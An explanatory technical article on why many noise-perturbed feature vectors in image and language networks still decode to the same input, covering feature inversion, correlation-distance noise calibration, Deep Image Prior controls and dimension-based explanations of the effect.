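# Redundancy in neural representations: why many perturbed feature vectors decode to the same input

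## Feature vectors, decoding and the two ways in which many can map to one

Artificial neural networks process an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs is the input's feature vector at that layer. For example, a photograph of a dog has one feature vector at the third layer of an image classifier and a different one at the tenth. Researchers study these vectors to learn how much information about the photograph remains at each layer.

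One way to study feature vectors is to reconstruct the input from them. Reconstruction works well from many layers and, more surprisingly, also works from damaged feature vectors. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the feature vectors of images and texts. From many layers, they could still recover the original input after the noise had covered most of the original pattern. A single input therefore corresponds to a whole region of feature vectors, although the network computes only one of them for that input. In this setting, redundancy means the extra vectors in that region.

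### Feature vectors in three kinds of network

A convolutional neural network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel, and the feature vector consists of all the grids laid end to end. VGG19, an image classifier from 2014, takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) lists the sizes of VGG19's layers. Layers in the first convolutional group have 3,211,264 responses. Those in the third group have 256 channels of 56 × 56 responses, or 802,816 numbers, which is still more than five times as many as the image. Those in the fifth group have 100,352, and the first fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, has only 4,096.

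Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector of fixed width, and add one extra vector for classification (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). Every later layer updates all these vectors without changing their width. For a 224 × 224 image and patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the paper's Base model has 197 vectors of width 768, or 151,296 numbers, at each of its 12 layers. The image contains almost exactly as many numbers, because each 16 × 16 colour patch has 768. The largest model in *DINOv2* (2023) uses smaller, 14-pixel patches and vectors of width 1,536, which gives 394,752 numbers for the same image.

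A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and holds one vector per token at every layer. The base version of *BERT* (2018) has 12 layers of width 768, so the feature vector of a 256-token passage at one layer has 196,608 numbers. Identifying one of BERT's 30,522 possible tokens takes only 15 bits, but each layer holds 768 numbers per token (though these also carry information about the surrounding words). Recent models are much wider. The Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers of width 7,168, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines language layers of width 5,120 with an image encoder of width 1,024. The largest language model that Onoo and colleagues tested has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their results do not directly cover current-size models.

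### Encoder, readout and readout region

The encoder f is the part of the network from the input to the chosen layer. For an input x, the vector f(x) is the clean feature. Almost all the networks discussed here are deterministic, so each input has exactly one clean feature per layer.

A readout, written π, is any procedure that takes a feature vector h and returns an input, or some property of an input such as its class. The most common one in this research is feature inversion, a search for the input whose feature vector lies closest to h. The readout region of an input x is the set of feature vectors that the readout decodes to x, within a tolerance fixed in advance. Onoo and colleagues call this set the "readout representation" of x.

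A toy encoder with four outputs makes this concrete. Let the input be three numbers a, b and c, and let

f(a, b, c) = (a, a, b, b).

The input (3, 5, 8) has the clean feature (3, 3, 5, 5). Given any four numbers (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), feature inversion looks for the a and b that minimise

(a − h₁)² + (a − h₂)² + (b − h₃)² + (b − h₄)²,

and the minimum lies at the averages: a is the mean of h₁ and h₂, and b is the mean of h₃ and h₄.

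No input produces the vector (6, 0, 9, 1), because its first two entries differ, but inversion still returns a = 3 and b = 5, the same as for the clean feature. It returns these values for every vector whose first two entries sum to 6 and whose last two sum to 10. These vectors form a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional feature space, so they can be arbitrarily far from the clean feature. But even a small change in a direction outside the plane alters the decoded input. Adding 1 to each of the first two entries, for example, changes a from 3 to 4.

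The same encoder also maps many inputs to one feature vector. The inputs (3, 5, 8) and (3, 5, −2) both give (3, 3, 5, 5). The output does not depend on c, so no readout can recover c from that layer.

These two relations are easy to confuse because "many-to-one" describes both. A layer has redundancy, relative to a given readout, when many feature vectors decode to the same input. If instead many inputs produce the same feature vector, the encoder has lost information that no readout can recover. Researchers call this invariance when the task does not need the lost detail, such as an object's exact position. Either relation can occur without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, the encoder f(a, b) = (a, a, b, b) has redundancy and loses nothing, while f(a, b) = a loses b and has no redundancy.

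The two ways do interact, though. Feature inversion on the toy encoder cannot determine c, so strictly it returns every triple (3, 5, c). The definition that Onoo and colleagues use requires all the inputs that a readout returns to lie close to the original. By that definition, the full triple has an empty readout region, and only the pair (a, b) has a large one. In practice, a search on a real network returns a single input, so a successful recovery does not by itself prove that no other input would have matched.

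A readout region also depends on the readout. Suppose the readout for the toy encoder copies the first and third entries and drops the others. It decodes clean features perfectly, but it turns (6, 0, 9, 1) into (6, 9). A readout that always outputs (3, 5) has the entire feature space as its region for that pair. Onoo and colleagues exclude this trivial case by requiring that the encoder and readout together recover at least two different signals correctly. This condition is weak, and the size of a region means little unless we also know how well the readout separates inputs in general.

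### Information loss in real networks

One cause of information loss is the ReLU function, which many networks apply. It replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −7 become indistinguishable. Narrow layers also lose information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured the combined effect in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the patch of numbers that a layer's filters read at one position and tested how much of its variance a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output there. In seven of the nine networks, the share fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers with filters wider than a single position.

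Those figures can overstate what a layer loses as a whole. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 128 channels in and out reduces each patch of 1,152 numbers to 128. But neighbouring patches overlap, and if the filters move one position at a time, the layer outputs as many numbers as it receives. The decoder was also simple, and Spiridonov and colleagues recovered more from narrow layers by using larger decoders.

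The effect on whole images is visible in the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They took the last 1,000 numbers that a classifier computes before its class probabilities, and searched for images that would produce the same numbers as a reference photograph. They show five different images that do so almost equally well. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and scales. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the term in the search that favours natural-looking images, the feature vectors still matched closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural. (Such pairs of clearly different inputs with nearly the same feature vector, known as feature collisions, matter for robustness.)

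Huang, Panwar and colleagues build an interpretation method on this relation in *InversionView*. They hold one feature vector fixed, use a trained decoder to sample inputs that give similar vectors, and treat that set of inputs as the information the vector carries. An experiment on redundancy instead holds the input fixed and varies the vector.

### Correlation distance

Onoo and colleagues measure how far a perturbed vector lies from the clean feature by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation coefficient of the two vectors. To calculate the coefficient, they subtract each vector's mean from its entries, multiply the two resulting vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the centred vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 for vectors with the same pattern, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.

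The toy vectors (3, 3, 5, 5) and (6, 0, 9, 1) both have a mean of 4. Subtracting the mean from each entry leaves (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (2, −4, 5, −3). The products of matching entries sum to −2 + 4 + 5 − 3 = 4, and the lengths of the centered vectors are 2 and about 7.35. The correlation coefficient is therefore 4 / 14.7, or about 0.27, and the correlation distance is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73.

| Feature vector | Decoded a and b | Correlation distance from (3, 3, 5, 5) |
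|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5) | 3 and 5 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 5, 5) | 3 and 5 | 0.18 |
| (6, 0, 9, 1) | 3 and 5 | 0.73 |
| (4, 4, 6, 6) | 4 and 6 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 3, 3) | 5 and 3 | 2 |

The fourth row shows a weakness. Adding the same amount to every entry, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, leaves correlation distance at 0 even where the decoded input changes. Onoo and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a proper metric. They chose it because it has no units and does not depend on the number of entries, so distances in a layer of 4,096 numbers can be compared with those in a layer of 800,000. The weakness probably matters little in their experiments, because random noise over thousands of entries hardly ever amounts to a uniform shift. It would matter more for deliberately chosen perturbations. A distance of 0.8 means a correlation coefficient of 0.2, at which the clean pattern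 accounts for 4% of the variance in the perturbed vector.

### Other things called redundancy

Engineers often delete, or prune, some of a trained network's weights with little effect on its output, and they call those weights redundant. They usually judge the effect by average performance over many inputs, whereas a readout region is defined for one input and a network with fixed weights. A weight of zero can be pruned, but deleting it changes no feature vector and so no readout region. Deleting the second and fourth outputs of the toy encoder, by contrast, leaves (a, b). Inversion recovers just as much from this shorter vector, but every change to it now changes the decoded pair.

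Training data can also be redundant, for example when the same photograph appears ten times, but that redundancy is a property of the dataset. Readout regions exist even for inputs outside the training data. Onoo and colleagues took the 64 photographs in their main image experiments from ImageNet's test images, on which VGG19 was not trained. They also distinguish their approach from information-theoretic measures of redundancy, which typically describe a whole dataset.

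### Origin of the research

Image inversion for convolutional networks goes back to a 2015 method by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image's feature vector matches the target. In 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the decoding in a single pass and also tested it on perturbed features. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they replaced every non-zero activation with one fixed positive value, and the reconstruction hardly changed. Setting a random half of the entries to zero did more harm. Almost all the recoverable information in that layer lay in which units were active rather than in their exact values. Dosovitskiy and Brox did not measure how far a feature vector could move before recovery failed.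 Onoo and colleagues took up that question in October 2025, in work they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They introduce a measure they call representation size and make a philosophical argument about what counts as a representation. Their main finding is that inputs remain recoverable across a broad region around the clean feature. At a correlation distance of 0.7, lower layers of VGG19 still give close reconstructions of the image, and lower layers of BERT give near-perfect recovery of text at similar distances.

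## How the neighbourhood of an input is measured

Onoo and colleagues measure the region around a clean feature by adding more and more noise until the readout no longer recovers the input. For one image at one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the image x through the network and record its clean feature f(x).
2. Add random noise to every entry, scaled so that the noisy vector lies at a chosen correlation distance from f(x).
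3. Use feature inversion to find the image that best matches the noisy vector.
4. Compare that image with x. Recovery succeeds if the correlation distance between their pixels is below 0.1.
5. Do this at ten noise levels (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then 0.99) and record the largest one at which recovery succeeds.

The recorded distance is the representation size of x at that layer. For text, recovery succeeds if the token error rate, which is the share of tokens that differ from the original, is below 0.3. The formal definition is

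r_x = max { d(h, f(x)) : h in the readout region of x },

where d is correlation distance. The experiment only estimates this maximum, because it visits a handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions or more.

Both thresholds are lenient. A pixel distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.9, which a slightly blurred copy can reach, and a uniformly darker copy counts as perfect. Onoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other measures of image similarity and saw the same qualitative trends. The text threshold allows 76 wrong tokens in a 256-token passage. One passage recovered from the deepest BERT layer they tested, at a noise level of 0.4, counts as a success with an error rate of 0.28, although it begins "bye new zealand welcomeds roe world rookie tour" where the original has "New Zealand welcomes the World Rookie Tour".

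### Calibrating the noise

To hit a chosen correlation distance c, the experimenter has to know how strong the noise should be. Let h be the clean feature and Var(h) the variance of its entries. The noise ε has independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance σ². In a vector with many entries, the noise is almost uncorrelated with h, so the covariance between h and h + ε is about Var(h), and the variance of h + ε is about Var(h) + σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation coefficient:

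Var(h) / √(Var(h) · (Var(h) + σ²)) = 1 / √(1 + σ²/Var(h)).

The correlation distance c is one minus this quantity. Solving for σ² gives

σ² = Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1).

At c = 0.7, for example, 1/(1 − c)² is 1/0.09, or about 11.1, so the noise has 10.1 times the variance of the signal and about 3.2 times (√10.1) its standard deviation.

| Correlation distance c | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the signal | Share of the noisy vector's variance due to the clean pattern |
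|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2.29 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 3.18 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4.90 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9.95 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01% |

The scale is very uneven. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds noise equal to about a quarter of the signal, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the noise. Sizes of 0.73 and 0.81 correspond to noise of 3.6 and 5.2 times the signal, though they differ by only 0.08. The levels are mostly 0.1 apart, so the size measured for a single image is only accurate to about 0.1.

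### Searching for the image

The search minimises the sum of squared differences between the noisy vector and the feature vector of the candidate image. Onoo and colleagues run AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 10,000 iterations, with a learning rate that starts at 0.0001 and falls linearly to zero. The search takes about 20 minutes for one image at one VGG19 layer on an Nvidia V100 processor, with all ten noise levels run in parallel. At that rate, 64 images at all 16 convolutional layers would take about 340 hours.

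An image can match a feature vector closely without looking natural, so Onoo and colleagues favour natural-looking images by using a method introduced in *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017). In this method, a convolutional network turns a fixed block of random numbers into an image. The network has no training phase. Its weights start at random values, and the search adjusts them instead of the pixels until the generated image has the desired feature vector.

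The default untrained network has about two million weights, enough to produce almost any image, including pure noise. It favours natural images because gradient descent reaches them much sooner. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and slowly for the others. Stopping early when fitting a noisy photograph therefore gives a cleaner image. With a photograph damaged by compression, the output was largely free of the damage after 2,400 iterations but reproduced it after 50,000. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves, for a simplified generator, that early stopping removes noise from natural images in this way.

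Onoo and colleagues chose this prior because it needs no training data. A generator trained on photographs could fill in details that the feature vector does not contain.

### How much the prior contributes

The Deep Image Prior removes noise on its own, so a large representation size could come from the prior rather than from redundancy in the layer. Onoo and colleagues ran two controls to check this.

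In one control, Onoo and colleagues removed the image classifier and treated the pixels themselves as the feature vector. They added noise to the pixels, fitted the prior to the noisy image with the same settings as before, and compared the result with the original. The average size was 0.32, which corresponds to noise about as strong as the variation in the image itself. Without a prior, the best match to a noisy image is the noisy image, so the size would be about 0.1 at most. The prior therefore contributes substantially, but 0.32 is still well below the 0.81 they measured in VGG19's first layer and the 0.73 at the start of its third group. The control is less conclusive deeper in the network, where the size is 0.40 at the start of the fourth group, with a wide spread between images, and 0.11 at the start of the fifth.

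The figure of 0.32 may also understate what the prior can do, because the prior can start fitting noise well before 10,000 iterations. In one denoising example in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), with a learning rate of 0.0001, the output was closest to the clean image after 1,748 iterations. After that, the network increasingly fitted the noise. A smaller generator, such as the one in *Deep Decoder* (2018), would avoid this problem because it has too few weights to fit more than a small part of the noise.

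However, the searches on VGG19 ran for the same 10,000 iterations, so neither side of the comparison had the advantage of the best stopping point. Fixing the number in advance also avoids reporting the best result from along the way, which can be identified only by comparing each image with the original. *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* (Wang and Li, 2021) points out that most earlier work with the method has this fault.

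In the other, more direct control, Onoo and colleagues dropped the prior and adjusted the pixels directly, starting from random values and using a learning rate of 0.01. They tested all 64 images and all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, and describe their findings as robust to the change. Without the prior, the search has no preference for natural images, so any recognisable structure in the result has to come from the feature vector and the encoder. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that the prior explains the large sizes in the lower layers.

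### Searching for the text

Gradient descent changes quantities gradually, so it cannot be applied directly to tokens, which are discrete. Onoo and colleagues instead give every position in the passage a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the search adjusts these scores. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into proportions that add up to 1, and the language model receives a blend of token vectors in those proportions. A 256-token passage has 7.8 million scores with BERT's vocabulary. At the end, the search keeps the highest-scoring token at each position.

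The loss is the squared difference between the two feature vectors minus their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. The optimiser is again AdamW with 10,000 iterations, but the learning rate is 0.1.

Nothing in this search favours fluent text, so it has no counterpart to the Deep Image Prior. When recovery fails completely, the output is a string of unrelated words. However, the last step removes small errors in the scores, because the correct token only has to outscore the others, whereas every error in a pixel remains. A size of 0.7 therefore means the same amount of noise for a text as for an image, but not the same quality of recovery.

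### Readouts that learn from data

A trained decoder is much faster than a search. Dosovitskiy and Brox report about 5 milliseconds per image for theirs, compared with 6 seconds for the search method of Mahendran and Vedaldi. A search looks for an image with matching features, while a decoder learns to minimise the error in the image itself, averaged over its training set. The output that minimises this error is the average of all natural images that could have produced the feature vector, weighted by how likely each one is. Details that the vector doesn't determine are therefore blurred.

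That average depends on the training images. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one decoder to produce colour images from a hand-designed description of edge directions, which they calculated from greyscale pictures. These features contained no colour information, but the decoder often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly. It sometimes got the colours of other things wrong. The researchers also gave their decoders random feature vectors for the upper layers of AlexNet, and the vectors for the fully connected layers produced fairly realistic pictures. So a natural-looking output is weak evidence about what a feature vector contains.

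A trained decoder can also reveal information that a search misses. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search-based reconstructions from AlexNet's higher layers lost the original colours and positions, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovered both, at least roughly. To test whether the decoder was only guessing typical colours, they changed a red apple to green and to blue. The decoder reproduced the new colours even from AlexNet's last layer, so the colour information was still in the features.

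An exact inverse is not necessarily a better readout than a trained decoder. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small decoder for each stage of a network and chained the decoders together. The first step of the vision transformer is a linear operation with an exact inverse, but that inverse greatly magnifies small errors in its input, so they trained a decoder for this step too. If the exact inverse were the readout, the step would seem to have almost no tolerance to noise, even though it loses no information.

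Rathjens and colleagues' results for DETR, an object detector, show a weakness of pixel thresholds. Images reconstructed from DETR's later stages had a higher average pixel error than a featureless grey image, yet the researchers could still make out specific objects in them. Any pixel threshold strict enough to reject the grey image would also reject these reconstructions.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, bring in the most outside knowledge. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained an add-on network on ImageNet to steer a pretrained diffusion model with a classifier's last feature map. The aim was to produce a natural image that the classifier processes similarly to the original, rather than to recover the original itself. For the three classifiers tested, the cosine similarity between the features of the original and generated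 images was between 0.40 and 0.61, and the classifier's top prediction stayed the same for 63% to 81% of the images. This is useful for interpreting a classifier, but it would be misleading as a measure of redundancy because the diffusion model turns almost any feature map into a plausible photograph.

Other researchers use reconstruction to compare encoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on 115,000 photographs to compare SigLIP with SigLIP2, two image encoders of the same design with different training objectives. SigLIP2, whose training also included tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of the image, gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* also uses reconstruction to rank several families of encoders. These rankings use only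 unperturbed features, so an encoder that kept every detail without redundancy would rank at the top and still have a small representation size.

One could run Onoo and colleagues' experiment with a trained decoder instead of the search, but a failure could then reflect a gap in the decoder's training. At a distance of 0.7, the entries of the noisy vector spread 3.3 times as widely as those of the clean feature, and a decoder trained on clean features would not have been trained on such vectors. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that their decoder can give implausible images in parts of the feature space that the training data covers poorly, and Neukirch and colleagues likewise call for a way to detect unsuitable feature maps. Training on noisy features would narrow the gap, but the measured size of the neighbourhood would then depend on how much noise the training included. Search avoids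 these problems because it needs no training.

### Limits of representation size

The definition takes a maximum over the whole readout region, but the experiment only perturbs the feature vector in random directions. Scaling up the toy encoder (a, a, b, b) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it makes 5,000 copies of each number instead of two, and inversion averages them as before. Recovery succeeds if the error in each number is below 0.5.

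- Adding 0.5 to every copy of a makes recovery fail. The length of this perturbation is about 35.
- Random noise mostly cancels out in the averages. It has to reach a length of about 3,500 before recovery fails half the time.
- Opposite changes to the copies of a still cancel exactly, so recovery can succeed at any distance.

An experiment with random noise would find only the middle figure, which is about 100 times the distance to the nearest failure, and there is no true maximum. More random draws would hardly help, because nearly all of them behave alike in a space with this many dimensions. Representation size is best understood as tolerance to random noise, and it can be large even when there is a failure very close to the clean feature.

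Comparisons between networks can also mislead, because the calibration uses one variance for the whole vector. If one entry in a hundred varies 30 times as much as the others, those few entries dominate Var(h). At a nominal distance of 0.1, the other 99% of the vector is then really at a distance of about 0.45. Allakhverdov and colleagues report that vectors of unusual length are common in encoders like CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and they rescale every vector to suppress them. A small measured size in such a network could be partly due to uneven variance.

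A failed search also looks the same as missing information. In one of the BERT examples, the error rate in the deepest layer tested was 0.15 with no noise and 0.06 at a noise level of 0.2. Noise cannot add information about the text, so the extra errors on the clean feature must come from the search. The problem is more serious with CLIP, where Onoo and colleagues found that searches with the Deep Image Prior were unstable and often ended in an image of a single colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a decoder that reconstructs images from the last layer of another CLIP model, which suggests that at least some of these failures are due to the search.

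The experimenter can partly check why a search failed by comparing its final loss with the loss of the original image. The original's loss can be calculated because its feature vector differs from the noisy target by exactly the noise. If the search ended with a higher loss than the original's, it missed a better match. If it ended with a lower loss, a different image matches the target better under the readout.

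The prior can also distort the measurement in the other direction. Onoo and colleagues measured a representation size of zero at every VGG19 layer for images made of random pixels, and they take this as a sign that size reflects how well the network has learned to handle an image. But the Deep Image Prior is slow to produce such images, so the zeros may be due to the prior as much as to VGG19, unless a search without the prior gives the same result.

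## Why the neighbourhood exists: spare dimensions and information spread over many units

Feature inversion minimises a sum of squared differences, which is a squared distance in feature space, so it finds the vector nearest to the target h that the encoder can produce. The vectors that real images or texts produce form the feature manifold, a usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. For the toy encoder f(a, b) = (a, a, b, b), the surface is a flat plane in a four-dimensional space. Averaging each pair of entries in (6, 0, 9, 1) gives the nearest point on that plane, (3, 3, 5, 5).

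Every feature vector has a nearest point on the surface, so it decodes to something even if no input produces it. Some feature vectors must also decode to the same photograph, because feature space is continuous while the number of possible digital photographs is finite. Each colour value in a photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, so even an encoder that passes the pixels through unchanged has a readout region around each image, extending half a brightness step either way in each entry. Since some region is inevitable, only its width needs explaining.

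### The linear case

The width is easiest to calculate when the surface is flat. Suppose an input x consists of k numbers, and the encoder turns it into d numbers by multiplying it by a matrix: f(x) = Ax. Suppose also that A preserves all lengths and angles, which in symbols means AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix. Now add noise ε, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The input whose feature vector lies nearest to Ax + ε is

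x′ = Aᵀ(Ax + ε) = x + Aᵀε,

so the decoding error is Aᵀε. This vector has only k entries. Each entry is a weighted sum of the d noise values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so each entry again has standard deviation σ. A vector of n such entries has a length of about σ√n. The noise therefore has length σ√d, but the decoding error has length σ√k, which is smaller by a factor of √(k/d).

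Random noise spreads evenly over d perpendicular directions. Only k of them lie within the surface, and moving to the nearest point on it removes the noise in all the others. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, noise with σ = 1 has length 100 and causes a decoding error of length 10, so inversion removes 99% of the noise's squared length.

If a recovery counts as successful when the decoded input is off by a length of at most e, then σ√k can be at most e, and the noise can have a length of up to e√(d/k). With four times as many feature dimensions, the noise can be twice as long, provided that it is random.

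The same reasoning works for correlation distance. Assume that the entries of x and of Ax average about zero. Because A preserves lengths, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the decoded input is k/d times the ratio in the feature vector. Applying the noise calibration formula to both gives the largest feature distance c that keeps the decoded input within a distance t of the original:

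1/(1 − c)² − 1 = (d/k) · (1/(1 − t)² − 1).

For t = 0.1, the threshold in the image experiments, the last bracket equals 0.235.

| Feature dimensions per input dimension (d/k) | Standard deviation of the tolerable noise, relative to the signal | Correlation distance c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.93 |

When there are no spare dimensions, the noise carries over in full to the decoded input, but with a hundred feature dimensions for each input dimension, the input can still be recovered at a distance of 0.80. This encoder is untrained, so a large representation size does not by itself require any special property of a trained network.

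### How a prior lowers k

If a readout is biased toward natural images, the effective number of input dimensions is smaller than the number of pixel values. The readout filters out noise that would make the image unnatural, so noise can cause errors in fewer input directions.

*Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (Heckel, Huang and colleagues, 2018) analyses this effect for noisy images. If an image of n numbers lies in a known flat subspace of k dimensions, moving to the nearest point of the subspace leaves about k/n of the noise's squared length, as in the calculation above. The paper proves that the same rate holds, up to factors that depend on the network's depth and layer widths, when a generator network produces the image from a code of k numbers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its outputs lie on many flat pieces of at most k dimensions each, and random noise has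 only a small component along any of them. The proof for the search assumes a generator with random weights and layers that widen towards the output, but trained generators showed the same rate in experiments. If the generator can't produce the true image, the search removes part of the image along with the noise.

The Deep Image Prior is less strict, since it only favours natural images. Solving the linear formula for k gives a rough estimate of its strength. With the size of 0.32 that Onoo and colleagues measured in their pixel control, k is about 30,000, or a fifth of the 150,528 pixel values. The formula then predicts a size of 0.80 for VGG19's first layer, close to the 0.81 they measured. Without any prior, it predicts 0.59.

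The close match is partly luck, because VGG19's first layer distorts the image and the noise levels are 0.1 apart. Still, the calculation suggests that the effects of a prior and a wide layer multiply. The prior cuts the number of input dimensions by a factor of five, and the layer holds 21 times as many numbers as the image.

### A toy model with 100 neurons

Onoo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated population of 100 neurons that encodes a single number, a position between 0 and 1. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred position and less to positions further away. Its tuning curve, the graph of its response against position, is bell-shaped. The preferred positions are evenly spaced, so each position produces a bump of activity in the neurons that prefer it or a nearby position. As the position moves from 0 to 1, the bump travels along the population and the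 feature vector traces a curve through a 100-dimensional space, so k is 1 and d is 100.

They decoded each noisy vector as the position with the nearest clean feature. They then plotted one position's correctly decoded noisy vectors along the two directions in which the clean features vary most. The points covered a broad area around the curve. To change the decoded position slightly, noise has to resemble a shift of the bump, raising the activity of neurons on one side and lowering it on the other. Independent noise in 100 neurons seldom does this strongly.

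This tolerance has a limit. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020), which studies codes of this kind in the brain, distinguishes two kinds of error. Under weak noise, the nearest point on the curve is close to the correct one, so the error is small. Once the noise passes a threshold, the noisy vector can lie closer to a distant part of the curve, and the decoded position jumps. Narrower tuning curves reduce the small errors because they make the feature vector change faster with position. But fewer neurons then respond to each position, so the bumps of distant positions are closer together in feature space and jumps become more likely.

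*Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* (2013) points out that each extra input dimension adds another opportunity for a jump, which is a large decoding error. The √(k/d) formula covers only small errors, so it can overstate how much noise a strongly curved code tolerates.

### How many dimensions natural images have

Onoo and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism operates in deep networks, because natural images have a low intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. If photographs of one sculpted face vary only in two camera variables and one lighting variable, the set should have an intrinsic dimension of 3, however many pixels each photograph has.

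*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, eight times as many in a solid, and 2 to the power m times as many in m dimensions, so m can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. Using between 3 and 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits).

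If images have a low dimension, so do their features. Pope and colleagues note that the linear operations and ReLUs in an image generator cannot raise the dimension of their input. The same argument applies to an encoder such as VGG19. If photographs vary in only 43 ways, their feature vectors in VGG19's first layer form a surface of at most 43 dimensions in a space of 3.2 million. Studies that Pope and colleagues review also found that features are low-dimensional and that their dimension falls in late layers.

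The estimates are probably too low. Pope and colleagues checked their method on 10,000 generated pictures of one dog breed, varying how many entries in the generator's input vector were free to change. The estimates were between 10 and 19 with 16 free entries, between 20 and 32 with 64, and almost the same with 128 as with 64. This test leaves some doubt because the number of free entries is only an upper limit on the true dimension. In a clearer test, they added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197, probably because the dataset had too few images for so many dimensions.

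Later methods often give much higher figures. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites work showing that the neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension. It also cites estimates of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, derived from how a diffusion model removes noise. But diffusion models do not learn what happens at zero noise, so estimates based on them become unreliable on the surface itself, as *Energy Matching* (2025) explains. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) points out that the original proof for one such method, FLIPD, covered only flat surfaces.

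Researchers have not agreed on the intrinsic dimension of even simple images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the digit 1 and got estimates from 8 to 85. Its estimates for the sculpted face ranged from 3.5 to 26. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (November 2026) still called the low dimension of image patches an "empirical and conjectural premise".

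The exact intrinsic dimension of photographs would matter little for a readout restricted to natural photographs. If ImageNet had 4,300 dimensions, a hundred times the highest estimate from Pope and colleagues, the linear formula would still allow a distance of 0.85 in VGG19's third group of layers. But the search Onoo and colleagues used can also return images that look nothing like photographs, and the pixel control suggests an effective k nearer 30,000 than 43. The intrinsic dimension of photographs therefore explains less about their results than they imply, though it does show how much a stronger prior might help.

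### Curved surfaces

A vector can have more than one nearest point on a curved surface. The centre of a circle, for example, is equally close to every point on it. The reach of a surface is the largest distance from it within which the nearest point is always unique. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) gives the reach as the smaller of two lengths, the radius of the tightest bend and half the width of the narrowest gap between two parts of the surface that face each other.

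Decoding can become unstable even before that distance. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) states the standard bound. If two vectors lie within a distance h of a surface of reach r, their nearest points on the surface can be up to r/(r − h) times as far apart as the vectors. This factor is 2 when h is half the reach and 10 when h is nine-tenths of it.

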